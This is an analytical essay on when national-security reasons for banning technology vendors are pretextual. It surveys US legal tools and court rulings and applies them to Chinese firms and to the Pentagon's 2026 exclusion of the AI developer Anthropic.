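# Pretextual National Security Reasons for Technology Vendor Bans, and What They Mean for Restrictions on Frontier AI Models

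## What a vendor ban is and when its security reason is a pretext

A vendor ban is a government measure that stops some or all buyers from using a named company's technology. The United States and other governments have banned makers of mobile network equipment, antivirus software, drones and video apps, and in 2026 the US Defense Department excluded an American AI developer. The official reason is nearly always national security. Governments say that a hostile state might use the product to spy, or that the supplier might tamper with it when the buyer most needs it. The targets often reply that this reason is a cover for politics, trade or punishment. When the Pentagon added 65 names to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to go after Chinese businesses, according to the law firm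 WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

The text of a ban rarely shows whether its security reason is a pretext. An official who fears sabotage and one who wants to hurt a critic will both write that the vendor poses an unacceptable risk to national security, because Congress used similar wording in the laws they must cite.

### Pretext and three things that resemble it

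In the strict sense, a pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for an action. For example, a minister might bar a router maker because its chief executive insulted the government, but cite a spying risk that nobody in the ministry believes exists. Critics accuse the Pentagon of doing much the same when it excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* treats the exclusion as punishment for the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses that the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. In September 2026, a federal appeals court called that fear reasonable in a two-to-one decision (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A judge in California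 had already found, in a case about a separate designation, that the Pentagon illegally punished the company for its criticism.

A ban with mixed motives differs from a pretextual one because a real security concern and another aim both drove it. For example, a ministry's engineers may fear spying while the minister also wants to help a domestic manufacturer. Neither "pretext" nor "security measure" fully describes such a ban. The question is whether the ministry would have imposed the same ban if it had no manufacturer to help.

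Officials can also sincerely believe there is a security risk but have very little evidence for it. In 2021 a federal court blocked the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a military company. According to *Contrary to National Security*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, Xiaomi won because the court could test whether the Pentagon had adequately explained its decision, without anyone having to show that it was lying.

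A ban can also be too broad even when the security worry behind it is sincere and sound. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves communications equipment for sale, put foreign-made power inverters on its list of security risks. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current, and the government feared remote interference through network-connected ones. Three weeks later the FCC (2026) narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid, because the Defense Department had concluded that problems with the others would have only local effects.

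Some cases are hard to classify, including one in the same inverter notice. The Defense Department also exempted foreign-made inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. It argued that Congress and the President had already chosen to treat these inverters as domestic products to bring supply chains back to the US. A sceptic would call this industrial policy, since tax status does not change what a device's radio can do. But the credit excludes products made with material help from certain "prohibited" foreign entities, so eligibility does give some information about who made the inverter. The notice is consistent with both a mixed motive and a clumsy correction of an overbroad rule.

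The distinctions matter because a fault of one kind is poor evidence of another. An official may sincerely believe the stated reason for a ban that rests on thin evidence or is too broad. An official may also ban a vendor only to retaliate against it, even when the evidence proves that the vendor is dangerous.

### What outsiders can see

People outside the government have to infer its motives from documents, public statements and conduct. With the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, that evidence doesn't settle the motive. The department published an updated list in February 2026 and deleted it at once without explanation. The June version came out a few weeks after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, and it kept two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, that the February version had apparently dropped. The White House may have held the list back to avoid spoiling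 the summit, or officials may have needed time to correct a mistake about the chip makers. WilmerHale, which describes these events, offers no explanation, and the sequence alone isn't enough to establish one. Even if diplomacy did determine the date, that would be little evidence of whether the carmaker BYD or the internet company Baidu, both new in June, belonged on the list.

It is also hard to decide whose motive counts. Analysts write the threat assessment, lawyers draft the finding, and a political appointee signs it, and each may have a different motive.

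### The legal tools

US officials have at least nine legal routes to a ban or something close to one. What outsiders can read about the decision depends heavily on which law the government used.

| Tool | Who acts | What they must find | Whom it binds | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | Reasonable belief that a company acts, or may well act, against US security or foreign policy interests | Anyone sending the company the US items its entry covers | The same committee, on request; courts have little room |
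| Technology supply-chain rules | Secretary of Commerce | A tie to a foreign adversary, and an undue or unacceptable risk | Sellers and users of the product in the US | Federal courts |
| Covered List | FCC | Another body's finding of unacceptable risk | Makers seeking approval for new equipment; carriers spending federal subsidies | Federal appeals courts |
| Directive to agencies | Secretary of Homeland Security | A known or reasonably suspected threat to information security | Civilian federal agencies | White House budget office; federal courts |
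| Act naming a company | Congress | Nothing | Whomever Congress chooses | Federal courts, on constitutional grounds |
| List of Chinese military companies | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Ties to the Chinese military or certain state bodies, and operations in the US | The Pentagon as a buyer | Federal courts, with deference |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Supply chain risk from "an adversary", and no milder measure reasonably available | Suppliers and contractors for national security systems | Federal courts, with limits if the department withholds its reasons |
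| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Head of an executive agency | Supply chain risk from "any person", and no milder measure reasonably available | The agency's technology suppliers and contractors | D.C. Circuit appeals court only |
| Export licence requirement by letter | Commerce Department | Typically, an unacceptable risk of military or other dangerous use | The company that receives the letter | Courts have little room |

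The Entity List restricts supply to a company. Americans may still buy from a listed company, but nobody may send it the items specified in its entry without a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The committee that decides listings needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A majority of its members can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Foreign policy is a lawful ground for listing, so an official who lists a company for diplomatic reasons may need no pretext. Congress also exempted export controls, in the U.S. Code, from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Xiaomi relied on that statute, but a company on the Entity List has to find other grounds to sue.

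Commerce's technology supply-chain rules produce a longer written record. The Secretary issues an initial determination, the parties may answer it and propose fixes, and the Secretary then issues a final determination, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Final Determination* sets a 180-day limit for that last step unless the Secretary decides in writing to take longer. The rules apply only to technology with a foreign-adversary connection, so they could not be used against an ordinary American company. Commerce issued its first final determination under them against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*.

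Under the U.S. Code, the FCC must add equipment to its Covered List when another qualified body has found that it poses an unacceptable risk, and may not add it otherwise. The motive for a listing therefore lies with the body that made the finding rather than with the FCC. Congress can also require a listing without any finding. In December 2024 it gave security agencies a year to decide whether equipment from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel Robotics, posed an unacceptable risk, and it ordered the FCC to list all of it if the agencies reached no decision.

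Two of the tools in the table apply only to what the government itself uses. Homeland Security's directives bind federal agencies but don't cover national security systems, according to *BOD 16-03*, a notice from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The list of Chinese military companies was originally meant to name and shame them. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 the bar extends to many purchases that include their products.

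Three of the nine routes let one official move quickly against one company. The fastest is the "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to impose an export licence requirement on a named company without making a public rule. Under one provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a deputy assistant secretary may give the order orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

Until December 2024, a service or defence secretary using section 3252 needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. Congress then removed both requirements, which made the process much quicker. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, the secretary now consults officials within the department, explains in writing why the exclusion is necessary and milder measures won't do, and notifies Congress, without giving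 the company a hearing. Section 4713 is slower as written, because the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* gives the company 30 days to reply to a proposed exclusion. However, an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can exclude first and give notice afterwards. The company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit.

*The War on Anthropic* confuses these procedures. It faults the Pentagon for skipping interagency review and notice to the company under § 3252, which in its present form requires neither. Section 4713 does require notice, but allows delay in urgent cases. The article's other objections to the exclusion are unaffected, but anyone who treats skipped steps as a sign of pretext should count only the steps required by the statute the government used.

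Haste alone is weak evidence of pretext, because officials may take the quick route in a real emergency or out of anger. The quick routes produce thinner records, which give outsiders less information to test the stated reason.

### Frontier models and access to them

The same tools now apply to AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most people use one without holding a copy, by sending requests to the company's servers, which run the model and return answers. In that case, the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the company. But anyone can download the weights of open models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and keep running them on their own machines even if the developer or a government later decides that people shouldn't use them.

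That difference affects how a government can enforce a ban. To keep people from using a downloaded model, it has to police the users, but for a model on a company's servers it can give the company an order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company switched them off for everyone. The Harvard Law Review essay that describes this also raises a legal question that the order left unsettled, which is whether a company "exports" anything when a user abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Such an order is an access restriction, which limits who may use a technology and need not rest on any complaint about the vendor.

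### The main cases by date

- September 2017: Homeland Security orders civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software.
- April 2018: Commerce cuts ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, off from US suppliers, then lifts the ban in July after a new settlement.
- May 2019: Commerce puts Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List.
- April 2024: Congress orders the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to US app stores; from January 2025 President Trump declines to enforce the law.
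- June 2024: Commerce bans sales of Kaspersky software throughout the United States.
- February 2025: Australia bars DeepSeek from government devices.
- 27 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces that the Pentagon will designate Anthropic a supply chain risk; Anthropic sues in two courts on 9 March, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.
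- 12 June 2026: Commerce sends Anthropic the letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It readmits selected organisations to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and later withdraws the controls.
- August 2026: a federal judge in San Francisco finds one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic unlawful.
- 25 September 2026: the D.C. Circuit upholds the other, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, as Press Rundown reported in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

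## The case for deferring to the government's security judgment

Most of the bans on that list rest on a forecast of what a vendor, or a foreign government with power over it, might do. On one view, courts and other outsiders should accept such a forecast unless it is clearly unreasonable, even if they suspect officials also had other motives. Saboteurs hide their preparations, and officials often learn about them from sources they can't reveal. If a government waits for proof that its router maker will shut down its network, it may not get any until the network is down. Voters can also remove a government that gets a forecast wrong, but they can't remove a US federal judge, who is appointed for life.

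### The labourer without a clearance

In 1983 the US Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. Egan had convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, and had left two older gun convictions off his job application. He said he had paid his debt to society and had misread the form. The base had no work for anyone without a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which handles federal employees' complaints. The Board official who first heard the case ruled that the Navy had to justify its security decision with evidence. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the Board had no authority to review that decision.

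The reasoning starts from the premise that nobody has a right to a security clearance. Officials may grant one only when that is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so doubts count against the applicant. A refusal is a prediction that the applicant might give up secrets, under pressure or for some other reason, not a judgment of his character. Officials may base that prediction on circumstances other than his own conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. Justice Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, accepted that such prediction is "an inexact science at best". But he thought an outside board would do it worse, since it could not determine what counts as "an acceptable margin of error in assessing the potential risk". The decision therefore belongs to the agency head, who is responsible for protecting the secrets.

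Most of this carries over to vendors. Like the applicant with relatives abroad, a company whose home government can order it to cooperate could be judged a risk without having done anything wrong. But Blackmun said that courts hold back in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and several of the laws behind vendor bans tell officials what they must find and let the company challenge the decision in court. The case was also narrower than it is often taken to be. Fisher (2009) pointed out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that it began as a question about what Congress intended on clearances, though officials now cite it for broad and even unchecked presidential power.

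### A ban on a vendor that is probably innocent

A government might reasonably ban a vendor without any evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence ministry has a foreign company's routers in its command network. Its analysts put the chance that someone will sabotage the network through them in the next five years at 2 per cent, so the vendor is probably harmless. Sabotage in a crisis would do $10 billion of damage. Another supplier's routers would cost $50 million more, but the analysts put the chance of sabotage through those at 0.1 per cent. Switching would therefore reduce the expected damage by $190 million, which is more than the extra cost.

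The ministry's expected loss (the probability multiplied by the damage) is $200 million if it keeps the vendor and $10 million if it switches to the other supplier. Switching avoids $190 million of expected loss for $50 million, so the ministry should switch, even though there is a 98 per cent chance that the old routers would never have caused trouble. In general, a ban is worthwhile when the reduction in probability, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the extra cost.

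Any one of the following changes reverses the answer.

| What changes | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the ban | Does the ban pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $190 million | $50 million | Yes |
| The chance of sabotage through the vendor is 0.4 per cent | $30 million | $50 million | No |
| The routers serve an office network, and the damage would be $1 billion | $19 million | $50 million | No |
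| Only one other firm makes suitable routers, and they cost $300 million more | $190 million | $300 million | No |
| The other supplier buys the same parts, so its risk is 1.8 per cent | $20 million | $50 million | No |

A milder measure can also be better than the ban. Suppose the ministry could test every software update on an isolated network for $10 million, and that this would cut the vendor's risk from 2 to 0.2 per cent. Keeping the vendor would then cost $30 million in testing and expected loss, compared with $60 million to replace it. Section 4713, one of the two laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic, requires much the same comparison, since the agency must rule out milder measures.

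So banning a vendor that is probably innocent is not a sign of pretext. But a dishonest official could overstate the vendor's risk. With the ministry's other figures unchanged, the ban is not worth its cost if that risk is below 0.6 per cent, and few outsiders could prove that the true figure was 0.4 per cent and not 2. If the feared damage is $1 trillion, almost any suspicion would justify a ban, because the ministry should drop any vendor that is riskier than its rival by more than one chance in 20,000.

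Some facts are easier for outsiders to check, such as what substitutes cost, whether a competitor buys the same parts and whether anyone considered testing. Secrecy is also a better reason for keeping evidence from the public than from judges, who can read classified material in private.

The argument from accountability has a weakness here too. An official who lets in a saboteur faces an inquiry, but one who bans a harmless company will probably never learn of the mistake. The ministry's calculation also leaves out the vendor's losses. Officials who answer for only one kind of error will tend to ban too much, even if they are sincere.

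### A policy with a hostile history

In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry to the United States by nationals of eight countries, six of them with Muslim majorities. As a candidate he had called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States", and one of his advisers later said that Trump had asked him for a legal way to do it. The administration said that the listed countries shared too little information for US officials to vet their citizens, or posed other security risks. Opponents called these reasons a pretext for religious discrimination. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the US Supreme Court sided with the government 5–4.

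Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, considered how much weight the statements carried against an order that did not mention religion and dealt with a subject at the core of the President's responsibilities. He declined to rule on whether the statements deserved condemnation. Under an earlier case about a refused visa, the inquiry would have ended once the government gave a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Roberts assumed that the Court could go further and consider the statements, but the policy still only had to be plausibly related to its stated aim. It would survive if it could reasonably be attributed to "a justification independent of unconstitutional grounds".

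Roberts found such a justification in how the government had made the policy. Several departments had reviewed vetting information from around the world. Congress or earlier administrations had already identified the Muslim-majority countries on the list as security risks. The government had since dropped three Muslim-majority countries from the list, and it allowed exceptions and case-by-case waivers. The dissenters doubted the review because the final Homeland Security report was only 17 pages long. Roberts answered that a report's length is little guide to its substance, and even less to the internal papers behind it. He declined to second-guess the government's judgment that the policy would work, since such predictions involve "large elements of prophecy".

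The test is whether a security reason could explain the policy, which is much easier for the government to meet than a test of whether it did. A ban with mixed motives will nearly always pass, and a purely pretextual one may pass if officials assemble a plausible record to support it. The government loses only if the policy is "inexplicable by anything but animus". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court, accused the majority of accepting a "superficial claim of national security". Just Security's *Trump v Hawaii* pointed out that the justices could have found a middle way by weighing the President's words against the evidence for the security reason, or by treating what he said in office differently from what he said as a candidate.

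Roberts' best answer is that any other president could have issued the same order. If hostile statements were enough to invalidate a policy, a president who had insulted a dangerous vendor could no longer ban it, while his successor could, even though the vendor would be just as dangerous under both.

The case also concerned foreigners seeking entry, who have no constitutional right to it. An American company that says the government punished its speech starts from a stronger position, and Roberts repeated that courts do not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment. Neither the majority nor Justice Kennedy, who joined it, vouched for the President's sincerity. The majority expressed "no view on the soundness of the policy", and Kennedy added that officials whom courts can't review have all the more duty to obey the Constitution.

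### Anyone can allege bad faith

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government's reason for asking about citizenship in the census was contrived. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, dissented from that part of the ruling. He wrote that political opponents can easily stir up controversy with "accusations of pretext, deceit, and illicit motives". Almost every important decision involves senior politicians, consultation with other agencies, some reluctant staff and people who would gain from its defeat, and a determined critic can present all of these as signs of a plot.

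Thomas's example was a 2015 FCC order that put broadband providers under stricter regulation. A dissenting commissioner said the agency had changed course only because President Obama told it to. Republican Senate staff later cited the agency's meetings with sympathetic outside groups, unease among its career staff and its regular contact with the White House. Thomas thought this evidence was strikingly similar to what the majority had relied on in the census case, so a court could have thrown out the broadband order on the same grounds. He expected opponents of future decisions to "craft narratives" for judges, and warned that even a failed lawsuit would tie officials up in testimony and document requests.

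He wanted courts to keep presuming that officials act properly, so that when the evidence fits good faith and bad faith equally well, the judge assumes good faith. He also thought that an unstated second motive doesn't matter, and that a claim of pretext should succeed only if the official reason played no part in the decision.

This is a good argument against treating White House involvement or unhappy staff as proof, because honest decisions produce both. It is less persuasive as a reason not to investigate. An accusation may be easy to make, but a company still has to find documents that support it, and most officials with a real reason will have left documents too. Thomas also said in a footnote that claims that an official acted from an unlawful bias, such as religious discrimination, would need a different analysis. A vendor's claim of retaliation for its speech is much closer to that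 kind.

### Vendors that keep control

The Pentagon's supporters in its dispute with Anthropic also have an argument that doesn't depend on suspecting the vendor. Anthropic defended its limits on military use by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, thinks a military supplier can't reasonably keep that kind of control.

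Joel Thayer (2026) set out the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* on 28 August, a day after the San Francisco judge ruled against the Pentagon. He agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, and he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical product poses an operational risk to the military, whether or not it means any harm. Leigh Ann O’Neill (2026) argued in April, in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, that decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable under the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*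 (2026), finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

The worry about dependence is reasonable. An officer planning an operation needs to know whether the software will work, and it matters little to the officer whether it stops because of sabotage or the vendor's principles. But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier. Many suppliers attach conditions to their products, and one that states them openly differs from a saboteur, who relies on surprise. Planners can work around a known limit if both sides agree on what it covers. The Pentagon replies that the two sides did not agree, and that it could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

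### Judgments the experts never made

The main reply to these arguments accepts that officials know more about security than judges do. In Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, Yuvraj Tuli argues that courts should defer when the government decides whether to use a tool in its own military systems, and that *Egan* should still govern access to classified information. But he argues that courts should defer less when officials use a security power to impose a penalty that goes beyond the danger. Otherwise, he says, deference becomes a "labeling trick", because the government could turn any political dispute into a security matter by renaming it. This distinction is the first part of his proposed three-question test for courts.

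The invented ministry's analysts estimated the danger to a command network. If the minister then forbids every supplier to use the same routers in offices with no connection to that network, the 2 per cent and the $10 billion no longer apply, because the analysts never assessed those offices. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised a similar problem. Besides excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own purchases, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products. The San Francisco judge blocked the contractor ban and Trump's order, Reuters reported.

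Supporters of deference can answer that how far a ban should reach is itself a security question. Contractors' computers connect to military ones in ways a judge may not understand, and a judge who rules that some office is unrelated is making a forecast. That is a fair objection to a judge drawing the line alone, but a judge can determine whether anyone with expertise considered the wider ban without making a forecast. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the majority relied heavily on the review by several departments. Under section 3252, which no longer requires an intelligence risk assessment, a court may find very little expert judgment to defer to.

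This reply does not refute AFPI's point about accountability, since voters can hold a defence secretary responsible for a decision that no expert recommended. That point supports leaving the choice of weapons and suppliers to elected governments. It is a much weaker reason for courts to defer when a company says the government punished it for criticism, because the First Amendment also protects critics whom most voters would be happy to see punished.

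## The case for testing the stated reason against the record

A judge can notice that a ministry chose a ban before looking for a danger to justify it, even without knowing how dangerous the router is. Many signs of a false reason don't depend on secret intelligence. Outsiders can often learn when officials started work on a ban, whether the agency kept using the product, and whether the ban is broader than the danger justifies.

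Suppose a minister says that an engineers' report in June persuaded him to ban a vendor, but his emails show that he ordered the ban in March and told his staff in April to find a reason for it. Anyone who reads the emails can tell that his account is false without assessing the engineers' work. The vendor may still be dangerous, and the minister could still ban it after considering the report honestly.

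### The citizenship question

The leading American case on pretext comes from the 2020 census rather than from national security. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued because they feared that non-citizens would not fill in the form, and that an undercount would cost them federal money and seats in Congress.

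A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The first version of Ross's record was consistent with his announcement. Then, at the Justice Department's urging, he added a memo disclosing that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record was incomplete, the trial judge agreed, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages.

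The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed those pages and the officials' testimony. They showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted it, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office to request the data, though neither enforces the Act. When that failed, Commerce staff suggested voting rights. The Justice Department's civil rights division took an interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself, and Commerce staff and advisers supplied much of its request letter. The Justice Department then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

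Chief Justice Roberts, who had written *Trump v. Hawaii* a year earlier, found no single step improper, since new officials arrive with plans and ask their lawyers to find legal grounds for them. He held that a court may not reject an official reason just because the agency had other reasons it didn't mention, since politics, foreign relations and national security routinely influence policy. But Ross had given only one reason, and it "seems to have been contrived". Roberts wrote that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Under this ruling, an agency with mixed motives can still win, but it should lose if it invented its only stated reason.

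Ross lost even though a majority found, in another part of the opinion, that the evidence supported his decision. Without the citizenship question, the Census Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it asked. A court can also find that a stated reason is false without finding the true one. The trial judge concluded that Ross had acted for unknown reasons unrelated to the Act, and found too little proof that he intended to discriminate.

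The Court only sent the decision back to Commerce, which was free to give a better explanation. But the census forms were due at the printers within days, and the government dropped the citizenship question in July 2019.

A vendor would struggle to repeat this success. The government had conceded in the lower court that a pretextual reason would require sending the decision back, so the justices didn't have to settle that point. The plaintiffs also got the revealing pages only because Ross's own memo had shown that documents were missing. Roberts said that judges should look into officials' thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", and that the trial judge had done so too early even in this case. A company fighting a short, partly classified finding may never see enough evidence to make that showing.

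### When the government punishes speech

A company that says the government punished it for its opinions has an easier task in one respect, because part of the burden of proof can shift to the government. The rule comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), in which an Ohio school board refused to renew the contract of Fred Doyle, a teacher without tenure. The board cited his call to a radio station about a new dress code for teachers, which counted as protected speech, and obscene gestures he had made at students.

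The Supreme Court held that Doyle first had to show that the phone call was a substantial or motivating factor in the board's decision. If he did, the board could still win by proving that it would have dropped him anyway. Without that defense, a teacher who was about to lose his job for good reasons could keep it by calling a radio station.

Courts now apply the test for retaliation in four steps:

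1. The company said or did something that the First Amendment protects, such as criticising a policy.
2. The government then did something harmful enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking out again.
3. The speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the harm.
4. If the company proves all this, the government must show that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

Suppose a router maker's chief executive attacks a minister in a newspaper in May, and the ministry bans the company in June. The timing helps the company at the third step. But if the ministry's engineers had drafted the same ban in April, the government should win at the fourth. Suppose instead that the engineers had recommended only removing the routers from the command network, and the minister also barred every supplier from dealing with the company. The government can show that it would have removed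 the routers anyway, but it has no evidence that it would have imposed the supplier ban.

The fourth step handles mixed motives better than the census ruling does. Ross's critics had to show that he had invented his reason, whereas under *Mt. Healthy* a real security concern is a defense only if it would have led to the ban by itself. The fourth step also gives the government a fair chance to use its secret evidence.

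The test is harder to apply when the company's speech and its business conduct overlap. A vendor that refuses a buyer's terms and publicly explains why will say it lost the contract because of the explanation, while the buyer will say the refusal was the reason. A judge must also guess what officials would have done in circumstances that never arose, relying mostly on documents those officials wrote.

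### Three questions for a judge

Neither the census ruling nor *Mt. Healthy* settles how far courts should defer when officials cite national security. In Just Security, Yuvraj Tuli proposes a three-question test to fill that gap, and a judge could answer each question from the record.

His first question is whether the government made an operational judgment, such as a military's choice of its own tools, or imposed a legal sanction, such as an order that pressures third parties to avoid the vendor. The judge would then ask whether the security reason fits the consequence, since Congress gave officials each of these powers to deal with a particular danger. Finally, the judge would ask whether the documents and the government's conduct support the stated reason.

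Tuli thinks the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fails on all three counts. On the third, he points to the timing, President Trump's public attacks, and the Top Secret facility clearance and $200 million contract that the Pentagon gave the company before calling it a sabotage risk. The Pentagon could answer that it granted the clearance before the dispute, and that the dispute changed its mind.

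The first question is hard to answer. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is operational because it limits what the department can buy, but it also labels companies publicly and frightens off other customers. A poor fit between reason and consequence is also ambiguous, because sincere officials sometimes write overbroad rules, as the FCC did with power inverters. The third question is the most useful for establishing motive, because only it bears directly on whether officials believed what they said.

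Tuli accepts *Egan* on access to secrets but argues that courts can still hear constitutional claims in such cases. He relies on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed intelligence employee bring constitutional claims even though Congress had left such dismissals to the agency's discretion.

### Clearances as punishment

In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several law firms, accusing them of helping clients to weaponise the legal system. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Four firms sued and all four won. The Texas Lawbook reported that Judge Loren AliKhan found the order against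 one of them, Susman Godfrey, to be illegal retaliation, and that three other judges ruled essentially the same way.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, won a similar ruling in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) reports that Judge Amir Ali called the loss of Zaid's clearance "retribution" for his work. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*, so Ali was deciding who would probably win. It covered only Zaid, although the order that revoked his clearance had targeted 14 other people.

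The main precedent on the other side comes from the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears these cases. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and Lee said the real reasons were his race, national origin and protected speech. Judge Katsas (2024), writing for the court, held that *Egan* prevents courts from hearing such claims, even constitutional ones. Lee's failed tests at least gave the FBI a security reason, whereas the government revoked Zaid's clearance without explanation, according to Just Security. But that difference may not help Zaid if courts can't hear the claim at all.

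At a hearing in the law firms' cases in May 2026, a Justice Department lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts couldn't review a clearance revocation whatever the president's reason, including the person's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that one of the three judges, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent let the court decide the clearance dispute. The court heard Zaid's case the same day, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief supporting him, later listed it as awaiting a decision.

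Even if the government wins on clearances, the other restrictions in the law firm orders raise a different problem, because nobody needs a clearance to enter an ordinary federal building or to work for a government contractor. Most vendor bans are closer to those restrictions than to a decision about who may read secret files.

### The Pentagon's list in court

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies offers a rare chance to compare rulings, because several companies have challenged the same kind of decision.

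In January 2021, the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, the phone maker, and Luokung, a mapping company, as Chinese military companies. The 1998 law it used required it to show, roughly, that a company belonged to or was affiliated with the Chinese military or a government ministry. Its main evidence against Xiaomi was that the company's founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for entrepreneurs, and that the company was investing heavily in 5G and artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern warfare. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence far too weak to tie Xiaomi to the military, because hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the award, including the head of an infant formula company, and 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics.

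Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing in March 2021. In May he also blocked Luokung's, ruling that its dealings with Chinese state bodies did not make it their affiliate. The Pentagon soon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

By then Congress had passed a broader law that lets the Pentagon list "military-civil fusion contributors". These include companies that knowingly receive Chinese government help through science and technology programmes set up by Chinese military planners. The drone maker DJI and the lidar maker Hesai sued over their listings under this law, and both lost in the district court in 2025. Lidar measures distances with light and helps cars steer themselves. The judge in Hesai's case relied on lidar's military uses and the company's work with Chinese agencies, according to the trade site EVMagz. The law firm White & Case concluded from DJI's defeat that courts defer strongly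 to the Pentagon on listings and that listed companies need to prepare their evidence early.

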